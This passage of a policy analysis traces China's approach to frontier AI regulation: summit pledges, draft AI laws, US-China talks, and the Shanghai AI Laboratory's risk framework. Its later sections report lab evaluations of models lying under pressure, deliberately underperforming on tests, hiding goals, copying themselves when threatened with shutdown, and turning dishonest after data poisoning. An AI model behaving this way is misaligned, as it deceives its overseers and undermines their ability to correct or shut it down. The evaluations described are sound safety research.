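| Organisation | Internal accountability, with assigned roles and enough resources | Resources for dedicated safety teams |
| Testing | Risk assessment before deployment and, where appropriate, during training | Rigorous safety and security testing, such as red teaming |
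| Thresholds for severe risk | Each company sets its own | No pledge |
| When to stop | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | No pledge |
| Data | No separate core commitment | Stronger data security |
| Infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights, in a list of good practices | Stronger security for AI software and hardware |
| Transparency | A public framework, with more detail for trusted outsiders such as governments | More transparency and external oversight |
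| Research | Continued investment in the ability to keep the commitments | Frontier AI safety research, particularly on AI agents and embodied AI |
| Follow-up | Framework due by the Paris summit | CAICT asked for details by 15 March 2025 |

Red teaming means trying deliberately to make a model misbehave. Embodied AI is AI that controls robots and other machines.

The two pledges overlap on ordinary good management but differ on thresholds and on the promise to stop. I think these differences matter more than the missing word in the title. A company can set up a safety team, run tests and report that it has done so without deciding which test result would be bad enough to hold a model back. Dropping the frontier category makes some sense for this kind of pledge, because if the promises apply to all of a company's AI work, nobody has to decide which models are at the frontier.

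"Frontier" appears once, in Concordia AI's English summary of the sixth pledge. In both Chinese and English, "frontier" in a phrase like "frontier AI safety research" can describe either the AI or the research. Here it probably has its older meaning of "cutting-edge", because agents and robots are new fields of study, not a class of especially capable models.

CAICT, a research academy under MIIT, followed up by asking signatories how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety evaluations, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents tie safeguards to measured capabilities, so CAICT was recommending an approach that the six pledges had left out, though only as an example.

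### Paris and New Delhi

Chinese delegations became more senior as the summit texts moved away from frontier AI. Xi sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as his special representative to the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Zhang cited the Global AI Governance Initiative in his speech. China was one of more than 60 signatories of the final statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign.

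Chinese state media call the Paris statement 关于发展包容、可持续的人工智能造福人类与地球的声明 (statement on inclusive and sustainable AI for people and the planet). It is mostly about access, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not define frontier AI or continue the work on thresholds. Signing in Paris therefore did not commit China to what it had declined to sign in Seoul.

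India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 continued in the same direction. China, the United States, Britain and more than 80 other countries and international organisations endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration (新德里宣言). It mainly covers access to AI resources, economic growth, skills, science and trustworthy AI. "Frontier" appeared instead in the title of a separate set of company promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These concern sharing anonymised data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, and neither requires a company to check whether its model can help anyone build a weapon.

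### The China AI Safety and Development Association

At a side event in Paris, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up after Bletchley. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI development and safety research network". It puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name, and neither name includes the word "frontier".

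CnAISDA's founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and a second think tank under MIIT. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews, found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. The British and American institutes tested models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. CnAISDA did not appear to be set up for such testing, although some members ran their own evaluations, including checks on whether a model would help users make dangerous chemicals.

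Its official standing is also uncertain. Its leaders said they had the government's support, and Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. The structure lets Beijing take part in talks on frontier AI without choosing one institution to lead on the subject at home or imposing new requirements on developers.

### Whether any of this changed Chinese rules

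No binding Chinese rule adopted the frontier category from these texts, and the trigger for filing stayed the same. According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA had not yet turned its international work into substantive domestic safety policy by June 2025, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

The warning about long-term risks in TC260-003 is the most plausible example of the Bletchley Declaration's influence. TC260 issued the document four months after the summit, and the warning covers many of the same risks as the declaration. But the timing is the only evidence of a link, and the warning never became part of the filing tests.

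In January 2025, TC260 published a draft map of 24 current and future standards, with plans for work on loss of control, safety alignment and risk assessment. In March, an MIIT committee published a draft plan that included interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) and risk classification. Concordia AI read both as signs that standard-setters meant to address frontier risks. Both documents were drafts, however, and finished standards of this kind would often be recommended rather than mandatory.

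The state also began to treat AI as a security problem. The revised National Emergency Response Plan of 25 February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, Xi discussed AI safety at a Politburo study session on national security. Concordia AI traced both developments to a Communist Party resolution of July 2024, though they came within weeks of the Paris summit. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI in 2025.

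Singer and colleagues argue that Bletchley and similar meetings had a slower influence, by making catastrophic risk a respectable subject in Chinese policy circles and strengthening the experts who already worried about it. Those experts include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. This is plausible, and one CnAISDA member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, later wrote a detailed framework for frontier risks. But Singer and colleagues also thought that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. That motive would explain why it did so without changing the filing rules.

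### "Super intelligence" in Washington, 人工智能 in Beijing

The United States and China began discussing AI in their trade consultations in 2026, and neither side's public account of the talks used the word "frontier". Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held the talks during a round in New York that September. China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue (首次对话) under the trade consultations. The two governments had already discussed AI outside that channel, in Geneva in May 2024.

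Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House wording, and Xinhua's list of eight points of consensus gives the Chinese wording.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | 中美人工智能对话 (China-US AI dialogue) |
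| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 (risks and benefits related to AI) |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergency contact | Channel for SI incidents | Channel for AI incidents (人工智能事件) |

The two accounts match almost phrase for phrase, except for the name they give AI and the small difference in timing. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. When a reporter asked about this on 26 September, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The spokesperson kept using "artificial intelligence" (人工智能), as did Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

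"Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, which would be a narrower category than frontier AI, but the White House used it as a new name for AI in general. Neither government's term therefore refers specifically to the strongest models. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel.

In October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, described what the November talks might cover, citing people close to the Chinese negotiators. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as a major risk (重大风险) and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Such an agreement would depend on what a model had done, so it could work without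 a definition of frontier AI.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue on "superintelligence", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' longer account, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing "advanced models before their release". Phoenix TV's Chinese report, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), describes this as an exchange on 大模型测试规范 (norms for testing large models), using the ordinary Chinese term for large models where the English had "advanced models". It also puts 超级智能 (super intelligence) in quotation marks.

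Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carried Xinhua's account, in which the two leaders used different terms. Xi spoke of guarding against the security risks of AI and keeping it under human control, as in the 2023 initiative. Trump listed farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for cooperation. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account mentions no such guardrails, so BigGo's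 report needs better confirmation.

The promised November round probably did not take place as a separate meeting. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one, and on 24 November a photo caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as "set for November". Bessent may have regarded the Shenzhen meeting itself as the next step. Either way, the two governments had not agreed on a name for the talks. The caption accompanied an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, who wanted the two countries' next discussion to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

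## 2023 to 2026: proposals for a stricter legal tier

According to *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024), the State Council proposed an Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能法) in June 2023, and two groups of academics responded with competing drafts. Both drafts put heavier duties on some AI systems than on others, which the filing system for generative AI services does not do. Neither draft has legal force or uses frontier AI as a category.

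### Critical AI in the scholars' draft of March 2024

Six legal academics and an engineer from CAICT wrote the scholars' draft (学者建议稿). Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the drafting. CSET translated the text as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

The stricter tier is 关键人工智能 (critical AI), and Article 50 puts four kinds of system in it:

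- AI in critical information infrastructure, such as power or banking networks
- AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use
- anything else that laws or administrative regulations add

The third item is the one aimed at powerful models. It uses three measures, none of which assesses what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues gave no figure for any of them, whereas some foreign laws set a compute threshold. The English translation joins the measures with "and". If a model has to score high on all three, a huge model with few customers could fall outside this item, as could any model on its launch day, before anyone has used it.

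The state would also first have to identify critical AI and announce the results under Article 62. Under Article 53, the provider would then have to register within seven working days of the notice. A company could probably train and release a very large model before being told that the model was critical.

Developers and providers of critical AI would then have to:

- set up a specialised security body and give the authorities the name of the person responsible
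- assess security risks at least once a year, fix any problems and report to the authorities
- monitor risks and disclose them to users
- keep an emergency plan, activate it after an incident and report what happened
- report mergers, splits and closures

The authorities would assess critical AI regularly, inspect it at random and run emergency drills. If critical AI harmed someone, the provider would be liable unless it proved it was not at fault. A provider of ordinary AI would be liable only if it had failed in its duties.

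Much of this closely follows China's binding 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure (关键信息基础设施安全保护条例), which already require a specialised security body, yearly assessments and reports of mergers. Such duties suit a power grid's control system better than a model that might help someone design a pathogen. Under Article 42 of the draft, a risk assessment covers bias, effects on the public and individuals, security risks, ethics review and the adequacy of safeguards. An assessor could treat help with weapons as a security risk and test for it, but the draft does not require this test or set a result at which a company must withhold a model.

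Article 77 comes closer to a capability trigger. It would require developers of general AI (通用人工智能) to use value alignment, or training a system to act on human values. They would also have to carry out regular safety assessments "based on risks and system capabilities" and report the results to the authorities. But the draft defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields, so a mediocre chatbot could meet the definition as easily as the most capable model.

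The exclusions may matter more than the tier. Article 95 exempts AI research and "free and open-source AI" from the law entirely. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released strong models whose weights anyone can download for free. If such releases count as open source, a Chinese developer could release a model above the Article 50 level to the public without having to meet any of the critical AI duties. A paid service running the same model would presumably still be covered.

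### The model law's negative list

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS, 中国社会科学院), a state research institution, had already published its own draft, the Model AI Law (人工智能示范法), in August 2023. Zhou Hui (周辉) led the work, and Concordia AI organised the translation, which DigiChina published as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

The draft uses a negative list (负面清单), which Beijing had already applied to foreign investment. AI products and services on the list would need a permit, and the rest would need only a filing within ten working days of launch.

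1. A new National AI Office draws up the list. It considers how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or obtained it illegally.
2. A company applies before it starts to develop or provide anything on the list. It must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and it needs safety specialists, an emergency plan and a safety assessment report.
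3. The office checks the papers within 10 working days and decides within 45 days, or 55 if it needs an extension.
4. The company applies again if technical improvements, new uses or new kinds of user change the risks.
5. The office can suspend the permit after a major incident or repeated ones, and revoke it if the company fails to correct the problem.

The permit requirement is triggered far earlier than the Interim Measures, which do not cover a model until the public in China can use it. But a company applying before development has no finished model to assess. The fourth step partly addresses this problem, because a developer whose model turned out much stronger than planned might need a new permit.

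But the effect depends on what goes on the list, and the drafters left that to the office, requiring only that it publish the first list at least six months before the law took effect. The office could list every large general model or none. The criteria in the first step also concern AI that someone attacks or steals, so they fit a stolen model that helps hackers, but less clearly a model that behaves dangerously when nobody has interfered with it.

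Article 43 adds duties for every developer of a foundation model, listed or not and whatever its size. Developers must manage security risks, models and data, set fair rules for the companies that build on their models, help those companies comply, and stop serving any that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development, and publish a social responsibility report every year. China's Personal Information Protection Law already requires the largest internet platforms to have an outside supervisory body and publish regular reports.

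Zhou developed the comparison with platforms in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (Zhou, 2024), an article on having foundation model companies govern the safety of their own models. He argued that these companies are best placed to find and reduce risks, but listed serious weaknesses in relying on them: vague ethical norms, too little computing power for testing, the difficulty of assessing risk, and self-interest. An outside supervisory body is a reasonable answer to the companies' self-interest, but it does little about the shortage of computing power.

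The team has kept revising the text. Version 3.0, dated June 2025, retains the permits and the negative list, according to the summary by Zhou, Cao and colleagues in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. This version also adds a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, and tax incentives for smaller firms. Its contributors include Fu Hongyu of Alibaba, which the law would regulate.

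### The two drafts compared

| | Model law (version 1.0, 2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the stricter tier | Being on a negative list that the regulator writes | Being critical AI, which includes foundation models above an unstated size and scale of use |
| When the duties begin | Before development or provision | In practice, after officials identify the system |
| Permit | Required for everything on the list | Only where another law or regulation requires one |
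| Authority in charge | One National AI Office, with help from other departments | Existing departments, each in its own field, under a coordinating mechanism |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
| Research and open-source AI | No general exclusion | Research and free, open-source AI excluded |

If the percentage applied, a company with revenue of 10 billion yuan would face a maximum fine of 400 million yuan under the model law and 500 million under the scholars' draft. Either would be a large change from the Interim Measures, which contain no fines of their own. Both drafts apply the top fine to serious violations of any kind, so the maximum is no higher for the stricter tier. The model law also has a separate fine of up to 4% of revenue for working without a permit. In the translation, that clause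 cites Article 32, on requests for clarification, but the permit rule is in Article 24.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) called the model law centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft flexible and tiered. Several of them are listed as contributors to version 3.0 of the model law, but the articles of both texts support their description. The model law lets one office refuse permission, while the scholars' draft has many departments supervise what companies have already built.

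### From an AI Law to "comprehensive legislation"

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed an AI Law among the bills being prepared for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Such plans set priorities but don't bind the legislature to a date. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (Webster and Zhou), a forum on the model law, treated the draft as an early sign of how influential policy thinkers saw the State Council's project. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI expected the process to be long and complicated. The 2025 plan dropped the named law and included only a commitment to advance legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI (人工智能健康发展).

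On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee instead added AI to an existing statute, the Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法). The new Article 20 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this article, the state supports research on AI and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision (translation by Cowhig, 2026, in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*).

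The Cybersecurity Law is binding and outranks the Interim Measures, but Article 20 describes what the state will do and gives companies no new duties. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, noted that the article is in a chapter on support and promotion, and took the article as evidence that Beijing preferred adding AI clauses to existing laws over passing a separate AI law. Zou Xuegeng, the law professor whose article Cowhig translated, valued Article 20 because it put into statute a balance between development and security that had previously rested on lower-ranking rules. Both readings can be right. Ministries could cite the clause on risk assessment when they write stricter rules, but it does not require them to single out powerful models.

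A broad AI law returned to the official agenda in 2026, in vaguer terms. In its legislative plan of 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI and to improve legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But the plan includes no AI bill among the 14 draft laws scheduled for submission or the 28 in preparation.

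The Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan, as amended in April, is no more definite. It lists 34 bills for deliberation, none of them on AI. AI appears only among the preparatory items (预备审议项目), grouped with taxation, agriculture and online violence. Under the plan, the responsible bodies are to press on with research and drafting for these items, and deliberation will depend on circumstances.

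Ministers also worded their commitments carefully. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that in March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to introduce rules on airspace management within the year but only to accelerate research on AI legislation. Huanqiu reports that Vice Minister Wu Zeng later spoke of speeding up research on comprehensive AI legislation and progress towards it. "Comprehensive legislation" could mean a single AI Law or a short framework law with separate rules underneath.

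### The November 2026 announcement

In early November, reports circulated that China was preparing AI rules covering development through deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a machine-written summary that draws on Bloomberg, attributes the plan to China's economic planning agency. According to the summary, legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, while safety standards would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems.

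That difference matters because a recommended standard could tell a laboratory how to test a model during training without legally requiring it to. AiSeek says the rules would likely cover DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but it gives no draft text, timetable or criteria for deciding which companies would be covered. This is weak evidence that Beijing has decided to regulate models before release.

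Little in the announcement was new. The list of subjects for legislation repeats the State Council's May plan. *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (The Star, 2026) reports that the five-year plan unveiled in March had already called for a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI". Article 38 of the 2023 model law used nearly the same phrase and applied the duty to every provider, not only those on the negative list. The phrase specifies when risk management should happen, but not whether stronger models need more of it.

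### Whether China needs a single AI law

Supporters of a single law mostly argue that the present rules are disorganized. Wang Yi of CASS wrote in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that provisions scattered across different fields of law leave some risks unregulated and regulate others twice. The article treats trust as the central purpose of AI legislation and calls for a dedicated law that sorts AI by category and grade. Powerful models that a company keeps in-house are a good example of an unregulated risk.

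Zhang Linghan, the lead drafter of the critical AI tier, made a more limited case in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What kind of AI Law does China need?"). She favoured a law of general provisions (总则式) that would promote development and leave detailed regulation for later. By May 2026, in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), she was writing that China's approach was distinctive because it relied on rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems instead of a single overarching law. The two positions are compatible, but the second makes the law sound less urgent.

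Others think a full law would come too early. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University argued for "moving fast in small steps" because the wider effects of a new technology can take about a decade to become visible. Waiting works for harms that build up gradually and that regulators can correct, but it is a much less convincing approach to a model that could help cause a catastrophe soon after its release.

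*中国人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀 (Twenty-First Century), criticised calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation as driven by "risk anxiety" (风险焦虑). It argued that such calls treat AI as uniform, ignoring differences in ability, stage of development and setting. This is an argument against a heavy general law, but it could equally support special duties for the few most capable models.

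The scholars disagree more about what an AI law should contain than about whether to have one. When members of both drafting teams debated the question in *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the journal's editors described support for faster AI legislation as the mainstream academic view, but noted that scholars still disputed the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

The two lead drafters, Zhou and Zhang, have since found some common ground on the strongest models. In a 2025 article in *Science*, written with colleagues including Fu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, they praised China's exemptions for research and open-source models, but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse. Neither of their own drafts has a frontier category. AI Safety in China reports that they also wanted developers to give better evidence of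 their safety measures, and raised the possibility of a consolidated AI Law.

The negative list is more clearly still a current proposal than the critical AI tier, because the CASS team kept it in 2025. Nobody has formally withdrawn the critical AI tier, but neither tier appears in the 2026 legislative plans. Officials could create a stricter tier without waiting for an AI Law, because the Interim Measures already require departments to write rules or guidelines for supervision by category and grade.

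## 2025 to 2026: the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) and the social enterprise Concordia AI published version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (前沿人工智能风险管理框架), the most detailed Chinese scheme for grading AI models by the danger they pose. It is non-binding guidance for developers and was not issued by a ministry. Unlike the filing system, it ties safeguards to the harm a model could help cause, and it includes a point at which a developer should stop.

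### The authors and their standing

The laboratory is a government-backed research institute and a founding member of CnAISDA, the association that represents China among foreign AI safety institutes. Its director, Zhou Bowen (周伯文), co-wrote its test reports. The laboratory has no power to license or withdraw models or to fine anyone.

The framework came out in the same month as the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). His presence showed central government support for the conference, but no ministry has turned the framework into a rule.

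### The models and risks it covers

The framework is for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It uses "frontier" to describe the risks more than the models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the laboratory's first tests under the framework and defines frontier risks as high-severity risks associated with general-purpose AI. The tests included models with 7 billion parameters and models with 685 billion. The 7-billion-parameter models would not count as frontier AI under the Seoul definition.

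The laboratory's project site, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (AI45Lab), divides the risks into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse risks come from malicious outsiders, and loss-of-control risks come from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accident risks come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgements in settings such as critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a poor fit between the technology and existing institutions.

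### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, defined as a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to that outcome. A model can therefore cross a yellow line before it has harmed anyone.

To decide where the lines fall, assessors look at three things, which the framework abbreviates as E-T-C:

- The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model runs, including its users, the systems it can reach and the oversight available.
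- The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself.
- The enabling capability (C) is the ability that makes the harm possible once nobody adds further safeguards. Assessors pay most attention to "bottleneck" abilities, without which the harm could not happen.

The result puts the model in one of three zones. A developer can deploy a green-zone model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

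The laboratory links this approach to its "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve in step with capability. The name refers to the 45-degree line this would produce on a chart of one against the other. The "law" is a principle for developers and has no legal force.

### Cyber offence through the six stages

The framework has six stages: risk identification, risk thresholds, risk analysis, risk evaluation, risk mitigation and risk governance.

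1. **Identification.** The developer works out how its model could contribute to an attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the second edition of the test report, describe two routes. In "uplift", AI helps a human attacker do more than they could alone. In "autonomy", AI carries out the whole attack, from scouting the target to the final goal.
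2. **Thresholds.** Suppose the outcome to prevent is an attack that cuts off a region's electricity. That would be a red line. A yellow line might be a model that can find a software flaw and write a working attack for it without human help.
3. **Analysis.** The developer asks whether the model can run tools and reach live networks (E), whether its likely attackers are amateurs or professionals (T), and how well it can program and plan (C). It then tests the model before deployment and keeps monitoring it afterwards.
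4. **Evaluation.** The developer compares the findings with the lines and assigns a zone.
5. **Mitigation.** In the yellow zone, the developer can check users' identities, restrict what goes into and out of the model, and oversee where customers deploy it. It repeats this work until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. **Governance.** A risk committee, a review board and clear internal accountability are meant to ensure that the first five stages actually happen.

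The third stage can test whether a model is able to break into a server, which nothing in the GB/T 45654 assessment measures.

### The tests of July 2025

Chen and colleagues tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The tests covered seven areas from three of the four risk domains and left out the fourth, accidents.

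| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; going from a vulnerability to a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusal of dangerous requests, finding errors in laboratory protocols | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
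| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying the model and its software to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned |

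No model crossed a red line. Chen and colleagues also rated most of the tests on a six-point scale. Persuasion scored three, in the yellow zone, and both cyber tests scored two, one step short of yellow. The researchers added that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually declining in newer models.

Chen and colleagues deliberately left the result for biology and chemistry inconclusive. A model may know a lot about pathogens without being much help to someone trying to grow and spread one. They said they would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment before they could claim more.

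The green result for uncontrolled AI research comes from a test for hidden goals, which the second edition lists under the more accurate name "deceptive alignment evaluation". The test did not measure whether a model could do AI research well, which also matters for assessing the risk of AI improving itself.

Chen and colleagues measured general ability as well, using benchmarks for coding, reasoning, mathematics, following instructions, knowledge and work as an agent. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

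| Model | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GAIA (multi-step tasks with tools) | USACO (competition programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 77.8 | 86.7 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 69.7 | 86.7 | 50.3 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 69.7 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen-3-32b (Alibaba), reasoning on | 68.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405b (Meta) | 54.4 | 30.0 | 12.1 | 6.5 |
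| Llama-3.1-8b (Meta) | 25.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

The two DeepSeek models are a good argument against using size as a trigger. Both have 685 billion parameters, but R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, scored two and a half times as high as V3 on GAIA. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on all four tests. A parameter threshold would treat R1 and V3 alike, even though the models in the yellow zone for deception and self-replication were reasoning models.

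The models also weren't the strongest available. By July 2025 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI had released o3 and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the laboratory tested smaller or cheaper models from all three companies. The finding of "no red line crossed" therefore applied only to the 18 models tested, not to the frontier.

### What changed in version 1.5

The laboratory updated its test report in February 2026, with results for 13 models released by the end of January. Liu and colleagues said they repeated the work so soon because models had become much better at reasoning and coding, more were acting as agents instead of just answering questions, and researchers had identified new kinds of risk. Another reason was that open models accounted for about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

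The new selection was closer to the frontier and included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The eight Chinese models came from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. DeepSeek had two models in the first round but none in the second.

Liu and colleagues measured uplift in cyber offence using hacking puzzles from the CyBench benchmark. Models that reasoned better in general were also better at hacking. They solved easy and medium puzzles quickly but consistently failed when a task needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished code). They usually succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. These were the limits of models in January 2026, and such limits can disappear within a few releases.

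To measure autonomy, the laboratory added 17 more complex scenarios to its benchmark, PACEbench, which now has 32 environments. It also tried a defence in which one AI team repeatedly attacks a system while another repairs it, and reported that this fixed more vulnerabilities.

The other four updates were:

- **Persuasion.** Reasoning models were significantly better at changing opinions than earlier models. A new training method reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62.36% without making models less capable in general.
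- **Deception.** Mixing just 1% to 5% of bad examples into the training data was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only slightly.
- **Uncontrolled AI research.** The laboratory studied agents that build up memories and make their own tools. Some learned unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Agents that used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.
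- **Self-replication.** A new scenario tested whether agents would copy themselves when resources were limited and they faced repeated threats of shutdown.

The second edition has no new tests for biology, chemistry or collusion. This is a gap for biology and chemistry, where the first round's results were the least conclusive. The second edition's abstract also doesn't place models in zones, although the first edition's abstract did so for six of the seven areas. The second edition is more useful to someone who wants to make a model safer than to an official deciding whether to allow its release.

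### Framework 2.0

The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework itself in July 2026. It kept the same structure of six stages, red and yellow lines, and three zones. Version 2.0 has separate red lines for biological and chemical risks, which the 2025 tests had grouped together. It also has red lines for cyber offence, for large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. It has no red line for collusion, which the laboratory had tested in 2025 without assigning a zone.

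Many of the framework's safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model after launch. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its users are, filter their requests or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the model's weights, it can't do any of this with copies that others have downloaded. This was a serious weakness for a Chinese framework, because most of the Chinese models in the two rounds of tests were open-weight.

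### The open-weight companion

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer that signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu, published a companion to version 2.0, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The companion, which is also non-binding, goes through the same six stages, identifies the steps that need a developer's continuing control, and suggests replacements for them.

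The companion covers only open-weight general-purpose models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the current frontier. Tse and colleagues wanted to focus on the releases with the largest risks and benefits, without burdening the thousands of smaller open models that researchers and companies rely on. Its scope is therefore much closer to the Bletchley and Seoul definitions than the scope of the 2025 tests, which included many models far behind the leaders.

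The companion covers misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues left out loss of control and systemic risks because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these worse, and they promised to add them if such evidence appears. One of the misuse risks is that anyone running a downloaded model can switch off or remove the labels that Chinese law requires on AI-generated content.

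#### Why the triggers should be lower

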